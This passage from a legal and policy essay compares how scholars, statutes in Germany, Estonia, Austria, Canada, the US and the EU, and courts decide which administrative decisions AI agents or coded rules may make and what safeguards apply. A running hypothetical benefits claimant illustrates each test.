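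Real records can be just as uninformative. Brandes examined 25 statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, and 18 contained no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who falsified records. An authority that wants accurate records therefore has to compare some of them with the underlying files.

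### Consideration of the individual

A complete record with good reasons does not prove that anyone has thought about the applicant. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, argues that in many cases a human must do this thinking. His reasons are that a model lacks the lived experience needed to understand what a refusal would do to somebody, and that some laws require decision-makers to form their own view. For the second, he relies on Australian rulings that a minister who must consider people's submissions cannot simply adopt a summary of them. He makes an exception for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence or a red-light ticket backed by video, provided that people can appeal to a human reasonably soon.

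The argument from experience helps explain why Ana might want a person to hear her, but an exhausted official may feel very little while reading her letter. The argument from legal duty seems stronger because better models do not weaken it. It also rules out much existing practice, since busy officials often sign what assistants have drafted. Pasquale accepts this consequence and says that if the responsible minister has too many cases, the state may need more ministers, or parliament must give the duty to more people.

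His main example is Nevada's plan for a tool that drafts unemployment benefit rulings for human referees, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript, so a referee working at that pace would mostly be considering the draft.

Fixed rules in code don't take individual circumstances into account, but this is not always an objection to using them. If a legislature decides that residence depends only on the registration date, a person's reasons for being away are legally irrelevant, and a program that ignores them doesn't deny the person anything the law grants. If the statute meant actual residence, however, the same program would deny the person a great deal that the law grants.

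Even an AI agent that reads every letter may change how an agency as a whole considers cases. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, compares AI systems to indifferent front-line officials and warns that they can make an agency's moral dispositions too uniform. Among forty officials, some will be strict about deadlines and others will be moved by a bereavement. These differences make Ana's result partly a matter of luck, but they also let colleagues notice and question each other's habits. Uniformity helps an authority meet the test of consistency, so keeping more of this variety means giving up some consistency.

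### A person who answers for the result

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that accountability works only on those who respond to penalties. A penalty such as losing a promotion cannot be applied to an AI agent. They call an arrangement in which responsibility disappears an "ethics sink". In their view, AI does not make such sinks inevitable, because they result from how people design the technology and the institution around it.

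The framework has three requirements. Human lines of accountability must be clear and just, people who work with a system must be able to verify that it functions correctly, and authorities should introduce AI only where it does not damage legitimacy or the long-term stability that a civil service provides. Making one official sign 300 agent drafts a day may make accountability clear, but it is not just, because the official takes the blame for results they have little control over.

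When an official makes a decision, that official can answer for it. When code applies a fixed rule, the most suitable person to answer for the decision is whoever approved the code's reading of the statute, for example that "income" includes travel money. A decision by an AI agent probably requires two people to answer for it, an official who can reopen the case and a manager who is responsible for the agent's instructions, the choice of model and the threshold for referring files to officials.

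### Caputo's case for an auditable administration

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) gives the most developed argument that AI could make government easier to hold to account. It begins with what Caputo calls the capability-accountability trap. Government needed experts to deal with railways, mass unemployment and air pollution, but their decisions became too complex for courts, Congress and the public to follow. Since Congress created a railway commission in 1887, the law has responded by allocating authority, requiring reasons on a record and forcing disclosure. Judges who could not assess the substance of a decision checked the procedure instead.

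That procedure has become a burden. Caputo cites a recent revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and required the agency to process 700,000 comments. He interprets recent Supreme Court rulings against agency power as an attempt to make government comprehensible again by making it less capable.

Caputo thinks AI could remove the need to choose. He argues that accountability requires scrutability, meaning that outsiders can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it. AI could explain a refusal to the person affected, search a long record for a court, and show members of Congress which assumptions support a cost estimate. He expects it to help most with high-volume decisions on individual cases, and less with technical rules. When a decision depends on contested values, he wants AI to set out the options and leave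 the choice to democratic institutions, because letting AI decide could make a political choice look like a technical one.

He proposes three changes to the law. One is that agencies would add a Model and System Dossier to the administrative record whenever they rely on a new AI system for rulemaking or adjudication. The dossier would describe the system's role, how much people review its output, the data behind it, its accuracy for different groups, attempts to make it fail, and the agency's plan for monitoring it. It would also document what explanations the system can produce for individual decisions, log changes to the system, name the responsible officials and disclose any restrictions imposed by the supplier. Higher-stakes systems would need a more detailed dossier.

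The material-model-change trigger applies to model updates. A new version of a model can change who receives a benefit without any change to the regulation, and Caputo argues that the agency has then amended its rule in practice. He would look for effects on outcomes, the factors behind them, particular groups and the system's architecture. The overall approval rate is not enough to detect such changes. Suppose an agent accepts 3,000 of 5,000 late claims both before and after an update, but 400 applicants have gone from acceptance to refusal and 400 from refusal to acceptance. The rate is still 60%, but 16% of the decisions have changed. The agency would discover this only by running both versions on the same files.

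Caputo is less clear about what the trigger should require. He describes an updated dossier, public notice and an explanation of the expected effects, which he calls less onerous than full notice and comment. But he also writes that the existing process for amending rules should apply when an update changes the operative standard. The stricter version follows better from his premise, because if an update changes the rule, the agency should not avoid public comment merely by making the change in software.

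Under deference to audit, courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had documented, tested and monitored its system and had it independently verified. A challenger could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed. Internal units would audit first, external government auditors would check their work, and a central office would review the systems with the greatest impact. If a court found a system unlawful, it could send the matter back to the agency without annulling every decision, order a targeted repair, or have the supplier disclose its secrets confidentially.

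The plan depends on audits being cheap and good. Caputo concedes that it fails if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems, because the dossier would then just add paperwork. Suitable tests may not exist either. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, analysed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents. It found no benchmark that both used realistic public-sector tasks that depend on one another, as the steps of a real case do, and reported results on performance, cost and fairness. This does not defeat the proposal, because an agency can test a system on its own past files, but courts would at first be deferring to audits without an established standard.

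Even a good audit evaluates the system as a whole. An agent that wrongly decides 1% of 100,000 claims might pass, but each of the 1,000 people affected would still need reasons and an appeal. Caputo does want individual explanations, with citations that someone checks against the file. Applicants are safe when courts defer to audits only if the courts still require these explanations separately.

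### The case for human discretion

In *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, Anastasopoulos argues that governments undermine accountable, reason-giving discretion when they replace civil servants with AI. In an interview that Gultasli published as *Assoc. Prof. Anastasopoulos*, he adds that democratic legitimacy depends on people having their cases reviewed by another human. He expects AI to do well on average cases and badly on unusual ones, which he calls "automated majoritarianism". He proposes a "centaur" model instead, in which AI supplies one piece of information and a human official makes any decision that affects rights or raises serious questions of fairness.

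His claim about averages fits risk scores better than it fits agents. His example, COMPAS, predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, and he says it is not really AI. An agent that reads Ana's letter is not confined to a few statistical fields. It may still handle rare circumstances worse than common ones, and only tests can show whether it does. He also compares AI with officials who reason carefully about each person, whereas Caputo compares it with the boilerplate form letters that many refused claimants actually get, and with examiners who may not know why they refused a claim. Caputo's comparison is probably more realistic for a large benefits office, but it supports improving the letters as much as replacing the officials.

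The two also disagree about which errors are easier to correct. Caputo points out that correcting one official hardly affects thousands of others, whereas a court-ordered repair to an algorithm reaches every case it handles. Anastasopoulos replies, in effect, that an agency can audit or remove an official but may have to change both the model and the supplier to remove bias from an AI system. Each is right about a different kind of error. A city can correct a bad instruction on travel money in an afternoon, but may be unable to correct a bias the model acquired in training.

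They disagree most about obedience. Caputo hopes that developers will eventually align AI systems with statutory aims more reliably than agencies can align their staff, so that the law could relax some of its procedures. Anastasopoulos fears systems that serve elected leaders or suppliers instead of the public. Schmitz and Bryson likewise value the varied moral views of officials, who may question an instruction or report wrongdoing, and they warn that AI could weaken a bureaucracy's ability to resist extreme policies. On either view, a system aligned with the statute would be an improvement. But the head of the agency usually controls the system's instructions, and an audit arranged by the same person is weak protection against unlawful instructions. This seems to be the best argument for keeping officials who can refuse to follow them.

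Anastasopoulos admits that the centaur model has its own weakness. Governments adopt AI partly to save money, but careful human review is expensive. An office under pressure could keep the official in the procedure without leaving them time to disagree with the AI.

### Who may call a condition mechanical

Both sides assume that somebody has already sorted decisions into those fit for machines and those that need people. Caputo's category of high-volume, low-discretion decisions includes whether a medical condition meets the legal definition of disability and whether an invention is non-obvious. He describes the criteria as relatively determinate, but applying them takes judgment in both cases. Somebody also has to decide which cases are simple enough for Pasquale's exception and which decisions are about rights and so belong in Anastasopoulos's protected class.

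Drawing the line between fixed rules and judgment is a legal decision with consequences. If the city classifies residence as a fixed rule, nobody asks Ana about the seven weeks at her father's home, and at a hearing she can dispute only whether the dates are correct. But that classification assumes that "lived" means "was registered". The opposite mistake, treating a true fixed rule as a matter of judgment, does less harm to her rights because an official still hears her, though the city loses time and some consistency.

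The legislature has the best claim to decide which terms in a statute can be applied as fixed rules. It can debate in public whether to define residence as registration, for example, and voters can hold its members responsible for the choice. But it rarely goes through a statute condition by condition, and it may have left a term vague on purpose, so its silence should not count as permission to turn that term into a fixed rule.

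The agency knows the files and can see which terms cause disputes. But it also saves money whenever it closes a question to argument, so it has a financial interest in how questions are classified. Its classification therefore deserves weight only where the agency has published its reasons and a court can review them.

A software supplier knows what its product can process, which is useful for estimating cost but is not evidence of what the law means. In practice, a supplier may still settle that question by offering a date field and no space for an explanation. In its project *How AI transforms democratic governance*, the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden calls this spreading of authority "distributed discretion" and follows it through infrastructure, system design, legal determination and challenges by citizens. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that appeals and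 court-like procedures can improve how an online platform company uses its power, but do not show why the company should have it.

A model has no mandate either, and letting it move conditions into code would enlarge the area in which nobody questions a machine. But it could read every provision and every file, and flag cases where a supposedly fixed rule does not fit the facts. The safest arrangement is to let a model move a condition from code to an official, but never from an official to code.

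Abiri is concerned with whether people recognise authority as rightful, and recommends making rules in institutions they already accept, giving reasons they can understand and guaranteeing a credible second look. These principles suggest a public process for classification in which the agency would publish each condition, how it reads the key terms and whether code may apply them. It would invite comments before a classification took away a hearing, and again before the agency moved a condition from judgment to code. Applicants could also argue in their own case that a condition needs judgment. Without such a process, the classification should have no more force than guidance, and Ana could still insist that the city decide where she had lived.

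## How statutes and draft laws draw the line

Legislatures usually write one general test for automation and leave agencies to sort individual provisions under it. Some tests depend on the type of legal provision and keep discretionary decisions for officials. Others depend on how seriously a decision affects the person. The EU's data protection law and a recent Austrian draft rely more on safeguards, such as a right to have an official decide the case afresh. Because the tests differ, one country may let a machine decide a claim that another reserves for an official.

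### Excluding discretion in Germany

Under Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, whether a decision may be automated depends only on the legal provision behind it. A city could automate Ana's claim only if legislation allowed it. Because the section excludes decisions that involve discretion or a margin of judgment, an official would still have to decide whether to waive her €400 debt.

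The exclusion is narrower than it appears, because courts recognise a margin of judgment in only a few fields. "Good cause" for a late application would normally fall outside those fields. In that case, the wording of section 35a does not stop an AI agent from deciding whether a father's death excuses a delay, if legislation permits automation. The drafters probably saw no need to forbid this, because software at the time couldn't understand a letter explaining a bereavement.

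Germany's Fiscal Code and the tenth book of its Social Code use a different test, allowing full automation unless something in the individual case calls for an official. An electronic tax return must include a field where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should see, and an entry there is itself a reason for an official to handle the return. A field like this would have let Ana explain the seven weeks at her father's home.

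The Administrative Procedure Act protects applicants less on procedure than on who makes the decision. When an authority issues a decision by automatic means, the Act lets it skip the prior hearing, and also leave out written reasons if the circumstances don't call for them. Both exceptions are older than section 35a and suit mass notices that hardly vary. They would be poorly suited to a finding on good cause, although the authority must at least consider important facts that the applicant reports and the automatic procedure would not have found.

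### Estonia's successive drafts

Estonia has repeatedly changed where it draws the line since 2021. A 2021 draft law would have barred automation wherever the law gave an authority discretion or used an "undefined legal concept", the Estonian term for an open expression such as "good cause". Under that draft, a program could have applied the residence and income conditions in Ana's case only if the statute precisely defined "lived" and "income". An official would have decided everything else.

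Bill 634 SE of 2022 allowed an authority to automate decisions in typical cases if it had already set out in an administrative rule how it would decide them. A city could have stated, for example, that a death in the immediate family within a month before the deadline excuses a delay of up to three weeks. Code could then have accepted Ana's late claim because she met that rule, but an applicant whose closest friend had died would have needed an official. The bill in effect let agencies turn parts of a judgment into fixed rules, as the US Social Security Administration has done for small overpayments.

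Neither text became law, but agencies kept automating. In its account of the law it finally passed, the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, acknowledges that several fields already used automated procedures without an explicit legal framework to limit them. Illimar Pärnamägi, who heads the justice ministry's public law division, addressed parliament's constitutional committee on 2 June 2026. According to the committee minutes (Riigikogu, 2026), he said the working assumption was that agencies could automate a decision if it had a legal basis and no statute expressly forbade it.

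The ministry tried again at the end of 2025 with a draft that restricted technology as little as possible. During its own deliberations, the government added that decisions involving discretion or undefined concepts would need specific permission in the statute for the field concerned. The justice minister then asked parliament to remove the reference to undefined concepts. Pärnamägi explained that the term comes from legal theory, seldom appears in statutes and is not clearly defined. Since many statutory words leave some room for interpretation, he expected long disputes about which ones counted as undefined concepts.

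Isamaa, a conservative party, proposed a stricter amendment that would have banned automation whenever an authority exercised discretion or decided what an undefined concept meant. Speaking for the party, Helir-Valdor Seeder argued that a person, not a machine, should make discretionary decisions, and that the law should state this principle even as the use of AI grew.

Pärnamägi objected that most administrative decisions in Estonia involve one or the other, so the ban would cover most of them. He admitted that nobody had exact statistics. The estimate may also depend on what one counts, because a tax office can issue huge numbers of nearly identical notices under a few provisions.

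Ivo Pilving, who chairs the administrative law chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court, opposed heavy restriction for a different reason. He told the committee that officials already exercise discretion within instructions and a framework set by others. He cited forest felling permits, where software already handled some elements of the choice and where automation has also reached his own court. He accepted that some decisions, such as political ones, cannot be automated. He cared less about whether a person or a machine decides than about whether those affected keep their rights, including the right to be heard.

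His argument works well for an authority that already decides by detailed instructions, because moving those instructions into software changes little. It is weaker where officials depart from their instructions when a case calls for it, because software that always followed the instructions would remove that discretion.

The committee chose the minister's wording on 4 June by six votes to none, with one abstention, and rejected Isamaa's ban by six votes to one (Riigikogu, committee minutes, 2026). Parliament passed the law on 17 June by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions (Riigikogu, *Protokoll nr 110*, 2026). An authority may now automate a discretionary decision only in the cases and by the procedure that a special statute lays down, but it needs no such permission to automate the interpretation of an open term.

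The final version therefore treats judgment and discretion differently, while the 2021 draft treated them alike. An Estonian city could let an AI agent decide whether Ana had good cause, but the agent could waive her debt only if a special statute allowed it. Pärnamägi confirmed that parliament would have to go through the statutes for each field one by one to grant such permissions. This is slow, but it lets parliament decide where agents may exercise discretion.

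It also makes the meaning of "discretion" more important. German, Austrian and American law differ on whether a power to waive unfair debts is one discretionary decision, two separate steps or a single question of judgment. Under the Estonian test, the first reading would require a special statute for the whole waiver, the second only for the final choice, and the third not at all. The minister removed one disputed term from the bill, but lawyers can dispute the meaning of "discretion" nearly as much.

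In return for the wider permission, the law gives people a right to personal contact with someone who acts for the authority, and a right to be heard. The committee changed an "or" to an "and" so that authorities must inform both applicants and other parties of these rights. The authority must also explain how the automated procedure works, so that people know the reasons for a decision about them and how to challenge it.

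The committee spent much of its time on whether an automatic decision should carry an electronic seal, a digital mark that links a document to the institution that issued it. Pilving gave the example of a parent who applies for a kindergarten place and receives a reply that looks like ordinary correspondence. The parent may not realise that the reply is a final decision and that the time for challenging it has started. The ministry replied that many decisions now exist first as data. A motor vehicle tax decision, for example, takes effect in a database, and the system adds the seal only when somebody downloads a copy. The committee required the seal except on decisions that an authority may announce informally.

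There was less discussion of whether these safeguards are enough. In *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026), the University of Tartu's law faculty complained in February that the explanatory memorandum paid too little attention to effects on fundamental rights. It also noted that the ministry had asked for comments during the examination period. The committee later invited opinions from five institutions, including the university and the data protection authority, but only the Supreme Court sent one.

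### Grading decisions by their effect

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, covers systems that make an administrative decision or help an official make one. It assigns each system to one of four levels based on the decision's effects on people's rights, health or economic interests, regardless of whether the norm being applied is a rule or a grant of discretion. Level I decisions have little or no effect. Level II effects are moderate and likely to be reversible and short. Level III effects are high and difficult to reverse, and Level IV effects are very high and irreversible.

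Systems on the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement. On the two upper levels, people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision. Requirements for outside review, training and approval also rise with the level.

A department finds a system's level by completing a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces a percentage score. Scores above 50% lead to Level III. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for mitigation may deduct 15% from its raw score. A system with a raw score of 56% can therefore drop from Level III to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction rewards departments for testing and consultation. But the applicant still stands to lose as much as before, so the deduction makes sense only if these precautions reduce the number of wrong decisions.

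Ana's claim shows how hard the levels can be to apply. A refusal of emergency support is legally reversible because the city can pay her later, but a family without a habitable flat may meanwhile suffer harm that later payment does not repair. One assessor could reasonably choose Level II and another Level III. Since the level applies to the whole system, Level II would let a machine decide even the discretionary waiver, while Level III would require a human to make the final decision even if the only open question were the time between two dates.

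The United States uses a simpler division. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued to federal agencies in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply and must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular use.

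The words "principal basis" leave agencies some room for interpretation. If an agent recommends refusing Ana and an official signs after a minute's reading, the agency could describe the recommendation as one of several inputs. A better test of whether it was the principal basis would be how often officials depart from the agent's recommendations, and why. The memorandum also does not settle who may exercise a discretionary power, which still depends on the statute that grants it.

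The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, draws the line using both the effect on the person and the type of technology. It classes AI systems as high-risk when public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. But it defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, and its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written entirely by people. The city's code for subtracting dates would therefore fall outside the Act, while an agent that assesses good cause would probably be high-risk. This distinction is sensible for opaque models, but it does not cover coding errors like the miscounted travel money.

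Under the Act, a public authority that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, register its use and tell applicants that the system is involved. Before first using the system, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. These duties do not require a human to make each decision, and the Act does not settle whether an authority may automate decisions.

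The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for benefit systems and similar uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems that were already in service comply, which could leave an old system largely outside the Act for years.

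### Safeguards instead of exclusions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under one exception, a public authority may make such decisions if EU or national law authorises them and contains suitable measures to protect the person.

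For automated decisions based on a contract or consent, the Regulation says people must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. For decisions authorised by law, it lets the legislature choose the safeguards, which helps explain how Germany and Estonia can have such different rules under the same Regulation. The word "solely" is also a problem because an official may take part in a decision without influencing it, and EU courts have ruled on this issue.

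The Commission's proposals of November 2025 would also replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are lawful. Authorisation by law would remain one of those conditions, so little would change for a benefits office. The new wording could matter considerably for a company, because it would allow automation under a contract even where a human could have made the same decision.

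Austria's draft section 18a shows how a legislature might act where Article 22 leaves room for national law. Present law requires a human to approve every written decision, even when a machine produces notices in large numbers. Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a ministerial draft, propose ending that requirement for selected matters. They rely on a 1987 Constitutional Court ruling that a decision can be valid without originating in any particular person's thoughts. However, the decision must be attributable to an authority that had a determining influence on how the machine produced it.

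Under the draft, the highest authority for each field, usually a minister, would issue a regulation listing the matters that are suitable for full automation. The authority would consider how much time automation would save, how complicated the facts and legal questions are, and what current technology can do. Simpler matters would be more likely to qualify. The authority would have to document its reasons. Without such a regulation or a special statute, a decision that no human approved would have no legal effect.

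Matters that involve discretion can still qualify for automation. The notes cite scholars who think automation is possible especially where the administration can fix in advance how it will use its discretion, and who consider it feasible to define types of case beforehand for decisions with a simple structure. This approach is close to that of the Estonian bill of 2022. The Austrian version has an additional weakness, because the minister who saves money through automation also decides which matters are suitable for it.

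The draft compensates by giving people two ways to reach an official. They could opt out of full automation at the start of the procedure, and they could object to an automatic decision without having to prove that the machine was wrong. Filing an objection would set the decision aside and require a human to decide the case. Authorities would also have to prevent discrimination and publish which matters they automate, with information about the logic involved. Automating matters that rely on health data or other sensitive information would require a specific basis in statute, and authorities could not automate certain decisions on legal remedies.

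An objection protects only those who make one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an automatic system wrongly refuses 200 of 10,000 applicants, and 50 of those 200 object. Officials can then correct those 50 refusals, but the other 150 stand. The people who do not object may well be those who are ill, grieving or bad at dealing with letters. A regulation could reduce the problem by requiring an official to check a sample of uncontested refusals.

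Because nobody objects to a mistaken approval, the draft also lets authorities correct decisions on their own initiative. It offers parliament two variants. Under the first, the authority or its superior could change or annul unlawful decisions within six months. Under the second, they could change or annul decisions within three months without having to show that the decisions were unlawful, but they would have to spare acquired rights as far as possible. If the city's program had overlooked Ana's travel money and paid her, she would probably be better off under the first variant. She would have to wait longer to be sure of keeping the payment, but the city could take it back only if the decision was unlawful.

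Another part of the draft would avoid some disputes by providing for procedures that begin without an application, as Austria already has for family allowance. If the city paid emergency support this way, nobody could apply late, so the question of good cause would not arise. But registers record births more reliably than flooded flats, so the city would first need another way to learn whose homes had flooded.

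The draft also lets an authority give procedural advice through a chatbot. The conversation would become part of the file, and the authority would have to send the applicant a copy. If the chatbot told an applicant the wrong deadline, they would have written proof, which few people have after a telephone call.

### Raising the question when a law is drafted

All these tests apply after a law has been written, but Estonia has proposed considering automation earlier. Lehtmets (2026), in *Estonia Is Making AI Feasibility Assessment Mandatory in Its Legislative Process*, describes an amendment to the rules ministries follow when preparing legislation, which the government planned to bring into effect on 1 May 2026. Before drafting a law, a ministry would have to consider whether automation or AI could solve the problem. If the law later needs a new computer system, the ministry would also have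 to state in the explanatory memorandum whether AI could be part of it.

Ministries must analyse the possibility, but they may answer no. The proposal leaves the method open because the technology changes quickly. Its explanatory memorandum acknowledges that the effects are hard to predict and that officials will have more work. Lehtmets considers the change more effective than another strategy document because civil servants have to follow the drafting rules every time.

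The idea fits well with the new procedure law. If parliament must permit automated discretion statute by statute, the first assessment of a new law is a natural time to consider doing so. It is also the easiest time to define "lived" as registration or to say whether income includes travel expenses. But a ministry that asks only whether AI could apply a condition will increasingly find that it could, and may define open terms narrowly to simplify the software. The assessment would be more useful if it also required ministries to say which conditions an official should decide, and why.

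### Ana's claim under each test

The following table applies the tests to the emergency-support claim as if each law covered the city. It assumes that the statute defines residence and income clearly.

| Law or draft | Residence and income | Good cause for late filing | Waiver of the €400 debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Machine, if legislation permits | Machine, if legislation permits and courts review the term in full | Official |
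| Estonia, 2021 draft | Machine | Official | Official |
| Estonia, 2022 bill | Machine | Machine in typical cases fixed by rule | Machine in typical cases fixed by rule |
| Estonia, 2026 law | Machine | Machine | Official, unless a special statute permits a machine |
| Austria, draft section 18a | Machine, if a regulation lists the matter and Ana does not opt out | Same | Same |
| Canada, Level II | Machine | Machine | Machine |
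| Canada, Level III | Official makes the final decision | Official makes the final decision | Official makes the final decision |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Machine, if a law authorises it with safeguards | Same | Same |

The laws disagree most about the waiver. German law would not let a machine decide it, even though it is the easiest decision on Ana's file. The Canadian test at Level II would let a machine decide it, along with much less obvious questions, because the test is based on a decision's effects and does not account for whether a legislature entrusted the choice to a particular office. A test based on the kind of norm, like Germany's, protects that allocation of power but ignores how much is at stake.

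The laws differ on who may judge good cause, in a way that their drafters may not have intended. When only a person could read Ana's letter, it hardly mattered whether a statute reserved all judgment for officials or only discretion. Now that an AI agent can read it, the difference determines whether the agent or an official considers her father's death. Estonia's parliament faced this choice in June 2026 and allowed the machine to decide. Germany's section 35a has a similar result where legislation permits automation, through a distinction that German lawyers developed for judicial review.

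Residence looks uncontroversial in the table only because the statute is assumed to define it. If "lived" might mean actual presence, the 2021 Estonian draft would send the question to an official, but Ana would first have to persuade the city that the term was open to interpretation. Under the Austrian opt-out, she could ask for a human without winning that argument, and then explain the seven weeks. Estonia's right to personal contact gives her a similar opportunity, although the machine might still make the decision.

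None of these tests distinguishes between granting a request and refusing it. A special statute of the Estonian kind could, for example by letting a machine waive debts under €500 that arose from the authority's own mistake and requiring an official to make every refusal. Ana would have her answer within a minute, and officials would have more time for larger and more disputed debts. The legislature would still have to decide how much public money it would accept losing to the machine's mistaken waivers.

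## What courts have ruled on automated and rule-bound decisions

Long before anyone automated official decisions, courts had to decide how mechanical those decisions could be. American rulings on disability benefits and English rulings on discretion already cover much of what authorities now want software to do. Newer cases also address whether a program can make a legal decision at all and what the authority owes the person affected.

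### A grid of rules in place of expert witnesses

In 1979 Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition and high blood pressure, applied for disability benefits. Her claim reached the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) how far the agency could replace individual findings with general rules. Under the statute, she was disabled only if she could do neither her old job nor any other substantial work in the national economy, considering her age, education and experience.

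Until 1978 a vocational expert usually testified at each hearing about the jobs a claimant could still do. Critics complained that the experts treated similar claimants differently. The agency adopted the grid that Bell describes because of these complaints and its enormous caseload. In 1981 it had about 2.3 million claims, more than 250,000 of which needed a hearing. The judge at Campbell's hearing found that she was 52, had a limited education, had done only unskilled work and could still do "light work". Under the grid, enough jobs exist for someone with that combination, so he refused her claim. A federal appeals court reversed the refusal because the agency had not named any specific jobs, which left her nothing concrete to dispute.

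The Supreme Court sided with the agency. It held that the agency had to establish Campbell's own abilities from evidence at a hearing. But the number and types of jobs in the country are the same for every claimant, so the agency could determine them once, by regulation. It did not have to let claimants dispute those figures at each hearing, because the rulemaking had already tested them.

The grid the court approved allowed exceptions. The regulations told judges not to use it for claimants whose limitations it described inaccurately, and not to apply its age bands mechanically in borderline cases. The court pointed out that its earlier rulings in favour of deciding by rule also concerned schemes that let applicants argue that the rule should not apply to them.

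All nine justices accepted the grid, but two criticised the hearing. The result depended on whether Campbell could do light work, which meant lifting 10 pounds frequently and up to 20 pounds sometimes. If she could not, the grid would have entitled her to benefits. One doctor had written, without explanation, that she could return to "light-duty work". Another had reported that she could lift no more than 10 pounds. Campbell, who had no lawyer and limited English, said several times that she could not lift things, but the hearing judge did not ask her about it. Justice Brennan joined the ruling but thought the judge had neglected his duty to inquire, and Justice Marshall would have sent the case back. The agency later found her disabled from January 1981, after it considered emotional complications that the first judge had not explored.

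The ruling is good authority for coding facts that are the same for everyone. It also shows that a wrong result may have little to do with the code. A flawless program would have refused Campbell too, because any mistake was in the judge's input, "light work".

### The rule against fettering discretion

How many suitable jobs there are is a factual question with a right answer. Where a statute instead gives an authority a choice, courts in England and other common-law countries do not let it "fetter its discretion", meaning bind itself so tightly in advance that it no longer chooses. Authorities may still have policies. In 1918, in a case about the Port of London Authority, the English Court of Appeal accepted that an authority could tell an applicant its policy and refuse him under it unless his case was exceptional, provided it heard him first.

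The House of Lords took the same approach in 1970. British Oxygen had applied for investment grants after spending more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The ministry had discretion to pay grants for equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. The Lords upheld the policy because the ministry had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

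The same policy would be unlawful if a program rejected every item under £25 and gave applicants no way to argue their case. An AI agent could read their arguments, but this would make no difference if its instructions forbade it to depart from the policy. If the instructions allowed it to depart, the agent would be exercising the discretion.

An authority generally may not hand its discretion to somebody else unless a statute permits it. In *Ellis v. Dubowski* (1921), an English court struck down a condition in a cinema licence that allowed only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors, because the licensing committee had made an outside body the final judge of what the cinema could show. A city that automatically adopted the output of a supplier's model on waivers would be doing much the same.

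An authority can rely on other people's findings if it remains open to correction. For more than 40 years, Singapore's Registrar of Vehicles had calculated a registration fee from the customs service's valuation of each car. The car company Komoco disputed the figures, and the High Court held that the registrar had fettered her discretion. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2008. It held that she was entitled to treat the customs figures as correct until someone showed otherwise, and that Komoco had brought her no new evidence. An official could treat an AI agent's findings the same way, but only if she would actually depart from them when an applicant gave her good reason to.

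### France on algorithms that revise their own rules

French senators made a related objection in 2018 to a bill that allowed more individual decisions by algorithm alone. They argued that an administration using self-learning algorithms would give up its power to make rules, since it could not know in advance which rules the algorithms would apply. The Constitutional Council, which can review bills before they become law, upheld the provision in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the authority would not give up this power, because the bill allowed an algorithm to assess people only by rules and criteria the authority had defined beforehand.

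The council also relied on the safeguards in the law. The authority must state that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If a protected secret prevents that explanation, the authority may not decide by the algorithm alone. It also may not decide an administrative appeal by the algorithm alone.

The council also held that the duty to explain requires an authority to control an algorithm and its development well enough to tell people, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. An authority therefore cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

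A language model whose weights stay fixed between cases does not revise its rules in this sense, so the ban probably does not cover it directly. A supplier's update that changes how the model treats late claims comes closer to what the ban covers, if the city never approved the change. The duty to explain is a more immediate obstacle. Zußner and Wang's *Case 1* (2026) compares how different legal systems would treat a hypothetical refusal. In its French part, Maximilien Lanna concludes that if authorities cannot explain a machine-learning system, they may use it only to support a human decision-maker. He adds that since July 2020 a decision based on an algorithm has been void if it omits the required notice.

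### Italy's two teacher-assignment cases

After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign many teachers to posts around the country. Some had to move far from home while the posts they had wanted went to lower-ranked colleagues, and the ministry could not explain why. The teachers challenged both the results and the ministry's decision to leave the assignment to software.

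The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of teachers in April 2019 (judgment 2270). It generally welcomed automation for standardised procedures that involve many applications, verifiable data and no discretionary assessment. In its view, an algorithm is an administrative rule in mathematical form, so the people affected must be able to know it and judges must be able to review it. The rule must also provide a definite solution for every possible case, however unlikely. Because the computer has no discretion, officials must exercise any discretion when they design the software.

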